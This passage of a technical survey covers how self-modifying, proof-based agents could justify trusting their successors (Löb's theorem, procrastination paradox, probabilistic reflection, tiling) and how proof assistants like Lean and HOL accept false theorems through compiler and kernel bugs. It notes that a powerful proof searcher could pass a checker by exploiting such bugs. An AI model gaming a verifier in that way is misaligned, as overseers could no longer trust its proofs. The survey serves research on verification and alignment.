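The drawback is that when a successor proves a theorem about κ, its parent can conclude only the corresponding theorem about κ − 1. This matters when the goal doesn't mention κ. If the successor proves "if κ > 6, then this action is good", the parent can conclude only "if κ > 7, then this action is good". So an agent that may assume κ > 7 can approve a successor that may assume κ > 6, whose own successor may assume κ > 5. P can prove more when it may assume a larger lower bound on κ, and even κ > 0 lets it prove its own consistency. Each generation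 therefore loses some mathematical strength, as in the finite tower. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists a workshop write-up by Fallenstein on decreasing mathematical strength in one formalisation of the method.

Whether the agent has to press the button depends on how the designer states the goal. If the goal is "somebody presses the button eventually", the agent can't use its successor's proof when κ is 0, so it can't prove that waiting is fine, and it presses. If the designer rewrites the goal to fit the method, as "after κ steps, it is not yet too late to press the button", every agent can correctly prove that waiting meets the goal, and nobody ever has to press. No theorem is false in this case, but the designer has specified the wrong goal.

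A later variant gives the agents an oracle that answers questions about κ. Successors no longer lose strength, but agents can put off pressing the button forever. Allowing only goals for which every failure shows up after finitely many steps prevents this. One such goal is to output 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, adding 1 to each square, or to output 0 at the first departure from this pattern. The outputs 1, 2, 5, 0 meet this goal, while 1, 2, 5, 11 fail it whatever comes next. "Press the button eventually" is not such a goal, because an agent that has not yet pressed the button can still press it later. An attempt to extend the variant from numbers to ordinals contained an error.

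### The methods compared

| Method | Rewrites allowed | Goals covered | Cost | When somebody presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite tower from T₇ | 7 | Any | An assumption beyond ZFC, and one level of trust per rewrite | Step 8 |
| Visser's sequence | No limit | Any, but without a guarantee | False theorems, including that ZF is inconsistent | Possibly never |
| Fallenstein's sequence | No limit | Those whose failure would show at a definite step, including discounted utility | No trust in "eventually", and no proof that the chain will continue | Step 1 |
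| Pakhomov and Walsh's sequence | No limit | Also "for all k, there is an l" | A false claim about p, and ever longer proofs | Eventually, perhaps extremely late |
| Parametric polymorphism | No limit for goals that count κ steps, otherwise as in the tower | Safety for κ steps | A successor's theorems hold only for κ − 1 | Step 1, or possibly never if the goal is only that it is not yet too late |
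| Variant with an oracle | No limit | Those whose failure would show after finitely many steps | The designer has to exclude all other goals | Possibly never |

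## Changing the logic or reasoning with probabilities

A descending sequence of theories keeps ordinary logic but requires weaker successors or a narrower choice of goals. Some researchers have instead changed what a system can state about its own proofs, or have stopped requiring certainty. Either way, they need a substitute for the belief that everything the system proves is true.

### Assertible instead of true

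Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* starts with an agent that may act once it proves a sentence A. An assistant with the same theory reports that it has proved A, but doesn't send the proof. The agent now knows □A, and by Löb's theorem it generally can't get from there to A. Why not let it act on □A as well? That would deal with this case, but not with these:

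- The agent proves "A or □A". Either half would be enough to act on, but it may be unable to prove either half separately.
- A is the statement that every number n passes a test B(n), and the agent proves "for every n, □B(n)". This doesn't give it □A, because each number may have its own proof.

As an example of the gap between proving each case separately and proving all cases at once, let B(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in this theory". The theory can prove "for every n, □B(n)" by considering two cases. If n codes no such proof, a calculation proves B(n). If n does code one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including B(n). But if the theory could prove "for every n, B(n)", it would prove its own consistency.

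Deleting the □ signs doesn't work either. PA proves "if □(PA is consistent), then □(0 = 1)". Without the □ signs, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver adds a new predicate instead. A sentence is *assertible* if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics, that means an argument that really does justify its conclusion, not just a text that a checker accepts. We write Wφ for "φ is assertible". The rules are:

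- W(φ and ψ) if and only if Wφ and Wψ.
- W(φ or ψ) if and only if Wφ or Wψ.
- W(for all n, φ(n)) if and only if, for all n, Wφ(n).
- If Wφ(n) for some n, then W(there is an n such that φ(n)).
- If W(φ → ψ), then Wφ → Wψ.
- **Capture:** if φ, then Wφ.

The converse of capture, "if Wφ, then φ", is deliberately omitted because it would imply that every justification is sound, including any that relied on it. The logic is also *intuitionistic*, so "φ or not φ" isn't automatically available for sentences that contain W.

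These two omissions make the liar sentence harmless. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible by definition, but it is assertible by capture. This is a contradiction, so the system proves not L and, by capture, W(not L). To derive a contradiction from this, it would have to prove that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L. The closest it gets is "if WL, then W(0 = 1)", and without the converse of capture, W(0 = 1) doesn't imply 0 = 1. Adding the converse would make the system inconsistent, and adding "WL or not WL" would let it prove W(0 = 1).

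Now take a theory S that extends PA, add W with its rules, and add one more axiom, that all the other axioms are assertible. The resulting system proves

for every φ: if □φ, then Wφ

where □ means provability in this same system. The proof is an induction on the lines of a proof, much like the earlier argument that a Gödel machine's *proof* contains only true lines. The designers had to make that argument from outside, whereas this system makes its own argument about itself, with "assertible" in place of "true". It can even prove that its own consistency is assertible.

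Löb's theorem still holds, and it applies to W too, because the rules for W supply all three facts that the theorem's proof needs. The difference comes from Weaver's *box rule*, which changes the agent by letting it take any action on Wφ that the designers allow on φ. Then □A is enough, because it gives WA. "A or □A" also gives WA, because each alternative does. "For every n, □B(n)" gives "for every n, WB(n)", which is equivalent to W(for every n, B(n)).

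Acting on WA is safe for a sentence A of arithmetic if S is sound. Weaver proves that the system then never proves A, WA, WWA or any longer version when A is false. Consistency isn't enough, because if S is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, the system proves W(0 = 1), which can then be used to license anything.

### Letting the second agent act

An assistant that only proves theorems is now fine. This suggests letting a self-modifying machine rewrite its reasoning code, but not the code that decides when to act. A successor that acts is harder to approve, because each handover adds a W. Suppose the successor acts when it can prove that its action leads to WWWG, where G is the goal. The parent can then conclude only WWWWG. If the parent's own rule allows at most four W's, its successor's rule must allow at most three, and the limit reaches zero after a few generations.

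Weaver avoids this by leaving the numbers unspecified. Agent 1 needs κ₁ W's, agent 2 needs κ₂, and so on, with infinitely many axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. Any finite number of these axioms can hold together, for example with κ₁ = 100, κ₂ = 99 and κ₃ = 98, so they produce no contradiction. All the agents can then use the same formal system, and each can approve the next.

But no ordinary numbers satisfy all the axioms, since they would have to decrease forever. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard". It is hard to say what κ₁ W's in front of G mean, and the safety theorem covers only ordinary numbers of W's. The procrastination paradox also seems to return. To activate agent 2, agent 1 only has to prove that agent 2 will do something its own rule allows, and activating agent 3 counts. Every agent can therefore pass the job on, so that nobody presses the button. Parametric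 polymorphism, which also relies on an unspecified number, has a similar weakness when the designer states the goal badly.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* goes after the three facts behind Löb's theorem. In terms of knowledge, they are:

- **P1:** The agent knows every theorem of its logic.
- **P2:** If it knows φ → ψ and knows φ, it knows ψ.
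- **P3:** If it knows φ, it knows that it knows φ.

The paper proposes two systems that keep P1 and P2 but drop P3, for both knowledge and belief. The agent can no longer infer from knowing φ that it knows that it knows φ, or from believing φ that it believes that it believes φ. Both systems also leave out the rule that an agent which doesn't know φ knows that it doesn't know φ, because this rule would bring P3 back.

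In both systems, whatever the agent knows is true, whatever it knows it also believes, and its beliefs never contradict each other. They differ in one axiom:

| System | If the agent believes φ, then |
|---|---|
| Reasonable belief | it does not believe that it doesn't know φ |
| Supported belief | it does not *know* that it doesn't know φ |

The axiom for supported belief is weaker. A stronger axiom, under which an agent that believes φ also believes that it knows φ, would restore P3 for belief. Ahrenbach calls such an agent overconfident.

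By P1, the agent believes that its beliefs never contradict each other, whereas PA can't prove this about its own theorems. But beliefs that are consistent may still be false, so the agent can't treat a successor's beliefs as facts.

For knowledge, dropping P3 isn't enough to avoid a contradiction. Let K be a sentence that the logic proves equivalent to "the agent does not know K". If the agent knew K, then K would be true, so the agent would not know K. Therefore the agent does not know K. This is equivalent to K, so the logic has proved K, and by P1 the agent knows K. This contradiction, which philosophers call the knower paradox, uses only P1 and the rule that whatever the agent knows is true.

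Ahrenbach supports the claim of safety with a small model in which Löb's theorem fails for belief. The model has two possible worlds, and in one of them the agent considers only that world possible. P3 holds in this model, so the example can't show that dropping P3 helps. Löb's theorem fails there because the model lacks the self-referential sentence that the proof needs. To be safe with such sentences, the system would also have to restrict P1 or the principle that whatever is known is true.

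Designers of a proof-based machine have less choice about P3. It can be an optional axiom about knowledge, but for provability it is a theorem of PA. The designers could use "belief" to mean something other than provability, but Löb's theorem would still apply to any proofs the machine acts on.

### Theorems that are only probably true

Probability may enter simply because the hardware is unreliable. Schmidhuber would then extend the calculation of expected values from the environment to the machine itself, and have the proof checker allow for uncertain theorems. An observation theorem might become

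P(s_{6:9}(7775555) = '1001') ≥ 1 − 10⁻⁹

The principle "everything proved is true" becomes "every theorem holds with at least its stated probability." The machine then has to account for how much an error could lose. Suppose a rewrite gains 0.5 units if 1,000 such readings are all correct, and the chance that any of them is wrong is at most one in a million. If an error could lose 1,000 units, the expected gain is still about 0.499. If it could lose a million units, the same calculation gives −0.5, and the machine can no longer show that the rewrite is worthwhile.

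The checker can make mistakes too. If random faults make it accept one bad proof in a billion, checking each proof twice reduces this to one in 10¹⁸, as long as the faults are independent. They wouldn't be if, for example, a stuck memory cell caused the same error both times.

None of this avoids Löb's theorem. The line about P is a theorem of an ordinary formal system. If a successor will act on such theorems, its parent still needs the principle "if the successor proves that this probability is at least 0.999, then it is".

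### A system that almost knows its own probabilities

A more radical approach gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about those probabilities. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed this approach in 2013. The main idea, according to the excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), is that a language can't contain its own truth predicate but can contain its own "subjective probability" function.

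*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains the construction. A function P that assigns probabilities to sentences is *coherent* if a total weight of 1 can be distributed over all the possible interpretations of the language so that P(φ) is the weight of those in which φ is true. Contradictions then get probability 0 and tautologies get 1. The language also has a symbol for P, written here as P('φ'), and the question is how closely the symbol can match the function.

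An exact match is impossible. It would require

a < P(φ) < b *if and only if* P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

Let G be the sentence "P('G') < 1". If P(G) is below 1, the system is certain of that, so it is certain of G, and P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, the system is certain that it is below 1, so under the exact condition it really is below 1. Christiano and colleagues therefore keep only one direction:

The reflection condition is that, for every φ and all fractions a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

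Suppose P(φ) is 0.7. The system is certain that its probability for φ lies between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.6999 and 0.7001, and in every other such interval around 0.7. But an error smaller than any positive fraction is permitted, so the system need not be certain that the value is exactly 0.7.

That tiny error lets the system handle liar sentences. Let H be "P('H') < 0.7". If P(H) were 0.8, the system would be certain that H is false, so P(H) would be 0. If P(H) were 0.6, it would be certain that H is true, so P(H) would be 1. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.7, and the system gives a 70% chance that its probability for H is very slightly below 0.7.

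Christiano and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a coherent P with this property exists. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* notes that the proof doesn't provide a way to compute P.

The system's owner can rely on the system's account of its own probabilities being right to within any margin, however small. But a sentence with probability 1 can still be false. P(G) has to be 1, so the system also assigns probability 1 to "P('G') < 1", which is false.

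The system can't itself be certain that P is coherent and satisfies the reflection condition. Suppose it were. It is already certain that P('G') is below 1. By the reflection condition, it would be certain that P gives probability 1 to "P('G') < 1", which is G. It would then be certain that P('G') is both below 1 and equal to 1.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* further shows that the system can't assign any positive probability to these two claims together. This ruled out a plan to let the system treat them as likely and then gain strength by repeatedly assuming them. A comment on the result shows that a weaker claim, with a fixed margin of error, does follow for each formula separately. But a system needs one claim that covers all formulas, and the commenter recalled an unpublished argument by Christiano against that too, at least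 for small margins.

### The button again

Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox returns in this logic. In one version, Eₙ is the statement "some agent presses the button at step n or later", and the agent at step n presses the button unless P(Eₙ₊₁) = 1.

1. Suppose P(E₅) is below 1.
2. E₆ implies E₅, so P(E₆) is below 1 too.
3. By the reflection condition, the system is certain that P('E₆') is below 1.
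4. It is therefore certain that the agent at step 5 presses the button, so P(E₅) is 1, which contradicts line 1.

So P(E₅) is 1, and the same argument works for every other step. Every agent waits, certain that somebody else will press the button, so nobody presses it. The tiny error keeps the system from detecting the mistake, because the system can still believe that some agent sees a probability very slightly below 1 and presses.

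*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the same failure in reflective oracles, which grew out of Christiano's logic. An oracle can consistently answer that no individual agent presses the button but that some agent does, so probabilities alone don't make self-trust safe.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is computable. A logical inductor gives probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them at each time step. We can think of each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence turns out to be true. The inductor must set these prices so that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

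Classical arguments for the laws of probability assume a bookmaker who sees every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs. Demski and colleagues explain that logical induction requires only that the beliefs not be *easy* to exploit, since no real reasoner can see every consequence.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs. Let Pₙ be its probabilities on day n, let φₙ be a question for that day, and let Q be "on a certain later day, I will give φₙ a probability above p". Then, roughly,

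Pₙ(φₙ and Q) ≥ p × Pₙ(Q), minus an error that shrinks to 0 as n grows

Suppose the inductor assigns a 40% probability to later giving φₙ a probability above 90%. Then it already assigns a probability of at least about 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to both this happening and φₙ being true. The exact theorem slightly blurs the threshold p (90% here), because a sharp threshold would allow liar sentences.

This replaces "what I will prove is true" with "what I will be 90% sure of is at least about 90% likely". It is a real form of self-trust, but it doesn't license a rewrite:

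- The error shrinks eventually, but the theorem gives no date by which it is small. On any particular day, it could be large.
- The theorem covers the same inductor after more thinking, not a successor with different code.
- It is about beliefs, and a parent also has to know what its successor will do with them.

### Agents with no wish to change themselves

Demski and colleagues use a different notion of trust, in which an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. A design *tiles* if earlier versions of the agent always trust later ones. This trust requires the agent to expect no gain from overruling the later self's beliefs, but it doesn't require those beliefs to be true.

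Many agents fail even this test. Suppose someone who can predict an agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $10. On tails, he pays it $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After seeing heads, an ordinary agent refuses, since paying would now only lose it $10. So before the toss, it would want to rewrite itself to pay on heads.

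*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict. The agent judges every action by the probabilities it had at the start, so it pays the $10 without any rewrite. There are two versions. UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy, with an action for every possible observation, all at once. UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately:

π*(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | π*(o) = a)

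Here o is the observation, u is the utility, and E is the expected value under the starting probabilities.

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press either a red or a green button on each of two turns. It always knows which turn it is on, but it forgets its first choice before making the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice is red with probability 0.8, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red, although two greens would pay more.

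Demski and colleagues prove three tiling theorems, plus a variant in an appendix. In each, the agent never *strictly* prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

Theorem 1 concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes *policy fairness*, meaning that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. A robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to do so and then behave as if it had. Both policies look the same from outside, so they have the same utility, and rewiring can't be strictly better than pretending. The proof is only a few lines long, but it hardly involves trust in a later self, because a single calculation has already fixed every later decision. A realistic agent has to leave some decisions to a later self whose choices it can't predict.

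Theorem 2 applies to UDT 1.0 and adds a condition called *policy coordination*. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each of the first policy's actions must also look at least as good by itself. The condition excludes cases like the red button, but Demski and colleagues admit that it practically assumes the trust it was meant to explain.

**Theorem 3** has the agent reason about its own decision rule. Suppose it could now force its later self to take a certain action. The argument against doing so has five steps:

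1. By a finer version of fairness, forcing the action is worth the same as not forcing it and having the later self take it anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible combination of a present action and a later action.
3. The agent expects "whatever later action the maximisation picks" to be worth at least as much as that best combination. This assumption is called *faith in joint argmax*.
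4. A later self that maximises separately picks the same action as the joint maximisation.
5. The agent is certain that its later self will maximise. Adding this as a condition changes nothing, so the present action that is best without any modification is worth at least as much as forcing.

The proof depends mostly on step 3, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent doesn't have to predict its later action, but its estimate of that action's value must be at least as high as if it had predicted the action. The proof also needs expected values of statements about expected values. Christiano's logic could handle these, but not in any practical computation. The theorem covers only rewrites that change exactly one later decision and can't trigger further rewrites.

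Fairness also leaves out the rewrites that matter most to a Gödel machine. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, a new program that does the same things with half the computation has no extra value, even though a real machine could use the saved time to gain more utility. The theorems give conditions under which an agent won't abandon its way of deciding, but they don't provide a way to approve a faster version of it.

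Logical induction is a natural candidate for making this more realistic, but it doesn't fit UDT well. UDT relies on the agent's starting probabilities, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. UDT also has to consider every belief state the agent might reach. But on any day, an inductor gives probabilities to only finitely many sentences, all too short to describe its current beliefs in full. Demski and colleagues sketch some repairs and conjecture that a tiling theorem will follow.

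### Being right on average

A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens step 3. If the agent's estimate of its later self's choice falls short by at most ε, then forcing a choice can look better by at most ε, because the other steps in the proof don't enlarge the error. If the agent repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the rewards, the average error tends to 0.

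This still requires further conditions on the environment or the agent. One option is to assume that the agent's choice at one observation carries no information about its choice at another. Another is for the agent to commit to exploring, by trying every combination of actions infinitely often but more and more rarely. Each combination must then have a fixed average reward. The agent can explore without carrying out any irreversible rewrite because, by fairness, it can test the outwardly identical behaviour instead.

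An agent's average error rate can approach zero even if it never stops making mistakes. Suppose it misjudges a rewrite in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It then makes 1,000 mistakes in the first million rounds, or 0.1%, and the share keeps falling. This is quite good for an agent that repeats small decisions, but a single mistake could ruin a machine that may replace its whole program in any of those rounds.

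## How working proof assistants accept computations and proofs about proofs

A *proof assistant* is a program that helps people write formal proofs and then checks them. Proof assistants already perform two of the steps that a self-modifying machine needs. They turn the result of a calculation into a theorem, much as state2theorem does with the contents of memory, and some can infer φ from "φ is provable" under extra assumptions. People have used proof assistants for decades, so there is also a record of what goes wrong.

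Most proof assistants depend on a small core, the *kernel*. In HOL Light, the kernel is only about 400 lines long (Harrison, *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, 2006), and only it can create an object of the type "theorem". Bugs elsewhere in the program can normally do no worse than prevent it from finding a proof.

### Turning a calculation into a theorem

HOL Light takes the strictest approach and makes every step of a calculation an inference. One of its ten primitive rules derives s = u from s = t and t = u. To prove 17 × 23 = 391, it applies such rules to the definitions of multiplication and addition, and to theorems derived from them, until only 391 is left on the right. Users don't have to trust anything new, but a multiplication that a processor does in one instruction takes a long series of inferences.

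The proof assistant Lean has an evaluator inside its kernel, so a user can prove a statement by having the kernel run a procedure that returns true or false. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) does this on a large scale. A number is *powerful* if it is divisible by the square of each of its prime factors, and the conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. The first and third of three such numbers would have to be odd, because one of any two consecutive even numbers is not divisible by 4. The proof splits the range up to 10¹⁴ into intervals, and the kernel checks a list of the pairs of odd powerful numbers that differ by 2. There are seven pairs, starting with 25 and 27, and the number in between is never powerful (26 is 2 × 13).

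A cleverer program can shorten the run, if someone first proves that whenever the program returns true, the statement it checks has a proof. Fallenstein and Kumar note in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015) that this technique was important in the formal proof of the four-colour theorem. They also cite a 1995 survey by Harrison, who found no evidence that the technique had ever made an infeasible kind of proof feasible, though it sometimes saved a lot of time.

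Richard Weyhrauch's proof checker FOL, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, had a much more direct shortcut called *semantic attachment*. The user attached a program to a symbol of the logic, for example Lisp's addition routine to the symbol +. When the checker reached 2 + 3, it ran the routine, got 5, and accepted 2 + 3 = 5 without a derivation. Weyhrauch also attached FOL's own routines to the symbols of a theory about FOL's proofs. But the checker relied on the user to attach the right program. Someone who attached multiplication to + by mistake would get 2 + 3 = 6, which contradicts the axioms of arithmetic.

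Candle replaces that reliance with a proof. It is a version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues verified in HOL4, and its kernel includes a fast evaluator for simple programs on numbers and pairs. The user supplies an expression and the theorems that define its functions. The evaluator computes the result and returns the theorem "expression = result". Abrahamsson and Myreen proved once, for all inputs, that the evaluator's equations follow from the ordinary rules of the logic. In their experiments, the evaluator sped up some calculations by several orders of magnitude.

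Lean's *native_decide* command is closer to Weyhrauch's method. Lean's documentation describes how it works:

1. Compile an expression e whose value is true or false, with no unknowns in it.
2. Run the compiled program.
3. If it returns true, add the axiom e = true.

The new axiom closely resembles an observation theorem, since Lean accepts it because of a run, without deriving it. Until early 2026, a single general axiom covered all such runs, and the kernel called the compiler whenever it checked one of these proofs. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced that each run would get its own named axiom instead. The change doesn't make the runs any more reliable, but a user who asks Lean what a theorem depends on can now see every compiled run behind it and jump to the command that added each one.

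### False theorems from compiled code

An axiom from native_decide is false if the compiled program and the logical definition disagree. Malone (2023) gives a deliberate example of semantic attachment with the wrong program, defining *zero* as 0 but telling the compiler to use the code for *one* wherever *zero* appears. Lean allows such substitutions so that programmers can supply faster code. Lean can then prove that *zero* and *one* are different by ordinary evaluation and that they are equal by native evaluation. The same discussion includes an accidental case, in which the compiled code for Lean's library array-search routine didn't match the routine's definition.

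Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a later mismatch between a definition and its compiled code, which gave a fake proof of the theorem in Lean. The real proof that Anthropic formalised in Lean takes 13 million lines. The fake one uses a routine that cuts a piece out of a string. By the routine's definition, a one-byte piece starting at an astronomically large position is the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. The piece was therefore provably both empty and not empty, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from that contradiction. Lean's editor put its usual blue ticks next to the result, but the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on running compiled code, so a user who checked the list would have had a warning.

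Two other contradictions came from values that change. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, defined a value foo that gets a random byte from the computer and is true if the byte is at least 128. Lean evaluated foo as false in the proof of one theorem and as true in the proof of a second, which happens in a quarter of attempts. At the time, Lean reported that the resulting contradiction depended on no axioms.

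Rute (2025) used a counter that Lean keeps of the work it has done. A function adds x to the counter and returns the new total. Rute compared the function's results for x and x + 1 − 1, which have to be equal because the inputs are the same in the logic. With x = 100, the first call raises the counter by 100 before the second call reads it, so the compiled program reported that the two totals were unequal.

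A Gödel machine would avoid this problem because its observation theorems carry time labels. Lean's logic has no time steps, so `foo` is a single fixed value, and two accurate readings of a random byte can contradict each other. Native evaluation is therefore safe only for programs whose results are determined by their inputs.

### False theorems from the kernel

A mistake in the kernel is worse, because the false theorem comes without a suspicious axiom. Harrison describes two kinds of mistake in older versions of HOL. One was in the logic, which allowed definitions such as letting c mean "the type α has exactly one element", where α can stand for any type. The same c is then true when α is replaced with a one-element type and false when α is replaced with the type of truth values, which has two elements.

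The other kind was in the code. Almost all implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives involved renaming variables. For example, the expression λx. y stands for the function that ignores its input and returns y. If a program replaces y with x without first renaming the bound x, it gets λx. x, which returns its input instead.

People found several bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026, many with the help of AI. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces the error to nested data types, such as a tree that stores its branches in a list of trees. Part of such a definition bypassed the type checker, so a malicious program could get any statement accepted. De Moura's team had a fix an hour after the report.

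The independent checker nanoda, which could have served as a second line of defence, didn't have this bug. But it had a different one, and according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Independent checkers are very good at catching accidents, since two unrelated bugs rarely affect the same honest proof. They are less effective against someone looking for bugs, who only has to find one in each checker. Another bug, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, was less serious because, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat.

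In September, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed three more ways to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models. One was in the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test can miss a true equality, so it may confirm a = b and b = c but not a = c. The kernel stored confirmed equalities in groups, so it would accept a = c if it had already confirmed a = b and b = c. A carefully built input used this dependence on earlier checks to derive a contradiction.

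Another bug was in Lean's runtime, the layer that manages memory. The runtime counts how many places refer to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. It kept this count in 32 bits, so on a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the count wrap round and cause the runtime to free an object the kernel was still using. Other data could then end up in the same place. The kernel can accept a false theorem this way even if all its inference rules are correct, because the memory it reads has changed.

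Ordinary source code would not trigger any of these three. They matter to anyone who checks proofs from an untrusted source, which would include a self-modifying machine with a powerful proof searcher. A searcher that looks for any text the checker will accept will also accept text that passes only because of a bug in the checker.

### Checking an untrusted proof in 2026

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. For both, it recommends the tool *comparator*. Someone trustworthy writes a file with the statement to be proved, and the prover submits another file with the proof. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it, and checks that its statement exactly matches the one in the trusted file, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that every chosen kernel accepts it.

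Lean now comes with five kernels: the official one, nanoda, two that the manual describes as verified, and *Lean4Lean*, which it describes as partly verified. *Lean4Lean* is written in Lean and can check Lean's whole mathematical library. Proving parts of the checker correct has already exposed one soundness bug. The external checkers can't check a theorem that relies on native_decide because they have no access to Lean's compiler. The work on powerful numbers avoids that command because it requires trusting the whole compiler as well as the kernel, although compiled code would have been much faster.

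After all these checks, a user still has to believe that comparator and its sandbox work, that no proof exploits a bug in every kernel at once, and that the statement means what it seems to mean. The user also has to trust the logic. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) states that Lean's type theory is consistent if and only if ZFC plus infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals is consistent.

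For some theorems, the consistency of the theory that proves them is enough to guarantee that they are true. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) applies this to Lean proofs that a program never breaks a safety rule, since any violation would show up in a finite calculation. "This kernel never accepts an invalid proof" is the same kind of claim about a program. Users can guard against a faulty kernel by running the proof through an independent checker. Developers can verify the kernel using another theory or keep it short enough for people to read in full.

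### HOL Light checks HOL Light

Harrison tried to prove HOL Light correct using HOL Light. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, he could not prove HOL's consistency in HOL itself, so he proved two neighbouring results:

- HOL *without* its axiom of infinity is consistent. The proof uses ordinary HOL.
- The whole of HOL is consistent. The proof uses HOL plus a new axiom about large sets.

Both proofs build a model, which gives each type a set of objects. Without the axiom of infinity, HOL's basic type of individuals needs only one object, and the type of truth values has two. Every type built from these is finite (for example, there are four functions from truth values to truth values), so they all fit inside one infinite set, which ordinary HOL has. With the axiom of infinity, the model needs the natural numbers, the set of all their subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on.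 HOL can't prove that any set is big enough to hold all of these. The new axiom supplies such a set. It is a modest addition because ordinary set theory proves that one exists.

Harrison argues that proving the consistency of a weakened HOL is worthwhile because the renaming bugs would produce a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. He also considers whether a bug in HOL Light let it prove its own correctness. It would be an odd coincidence for a bug to affect only that proof, and Isabelle/HOL, a different program, can check proofs exported from HOL Light.

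The proof covers a handwritten model of the code. The model can't express some of what the real code does, such as testing whether two objects occupy the same place in memory. Harrison also left out the rules for new definitions. The old mistake with the constant c was in one of those rules, so this proof would not have caught it.

Kumar, Rob Arthan, Myreen and Scott Owens later added definitions and moved the work to HOL4. MIRI's *New paper* recounts that they proved HOL sound, meaning that anything provable in HOL is true in every model of HOL. *HOL in HOL* (2026) has new machine-checked proofs of soundness and consistency, with and without the axiom of infinity, and of completeness.

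### From "provable" to "true" in HOL4

The soundness theorem doesn't yet lead from □φ to φ, because "true in every model" is a statement about a formula, stored as a piece of data. Fallenstein and Kumar supply the missing link. They call the logic they are studying *inner HOL* and the logic they are reasoning in *outer HOL*. Their program turns a term of outer HOL into its inner copy, so that Suc x, the number after x, becomes

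Comb (Const "Suc" (Fun Num Num)) (Var "x" Num)

We can write ⌜Suc x⌝ for a description of just the text "Suc x". The text consists of a constant named "Suc", which takes numbers to numbers, applied to a variable named "x", which stands for a number.

To give the description a value, a model needs a collection of sets, and the type μ provides them. A function called to_inner sends each outer number to its own element of μ. For the term Suc x, the program then proves a *certificate theorem*, which in outline says:

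If the model interprets "num" as the set of all copied numbers, "Suc" as the copy of the function Suc, and "x" as the copy of x, then the value of ⌜Suc x⌝ is to_inner(Suc x).

Suppose x is 4. One way to get an element of μ is to take the description, look up its symbols in the model and work out the value. The other is to calculate 5 in outer HOL and copy it. The certificate theorem guarantees that both give the same element. (The full theorem also requires the sets in μ to obey the axioms of set theory, and the inner symbols to have the right types.)

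The program builds certificates for larger terms from the bottom up. For example, it proves one for "Suc" and one for "x", then combines them into one for "Suc x" using a general theorem about function application. A second part constructs a model that meets the conditions. It goes through the definitions in outer HOL one at a time and interprets each inner symbol as the copy of its outer counterpart. This took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof.

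Now let φ be a whole statement, such as "0 is not the successor of any number". The argument from provability to truth is short:

1. Suppose inner HOL has a proof of ⌜φ⌝.
2. By the soundness theorem, ⌜φ⌝ is true in every model, including the one that the program has just built.
3. By the certificate theorem, the value of ⌜φ⌝ in that model is the copy of φ's own truth value.
4. So φ is true.

HOL4 can prove this implication even for a false φ, such as "1 is not the successor of any number", but only under the assumption that μ is a strongly inaccessible cardinal larger than the type of individuals. Without that assumption, the proof would violate Löb's theorem, under which a consistent HOL can never prove "if □φ, then φ" for a statement it can refute. The outer argument therefore uses an assumption that inner HOL lacks.

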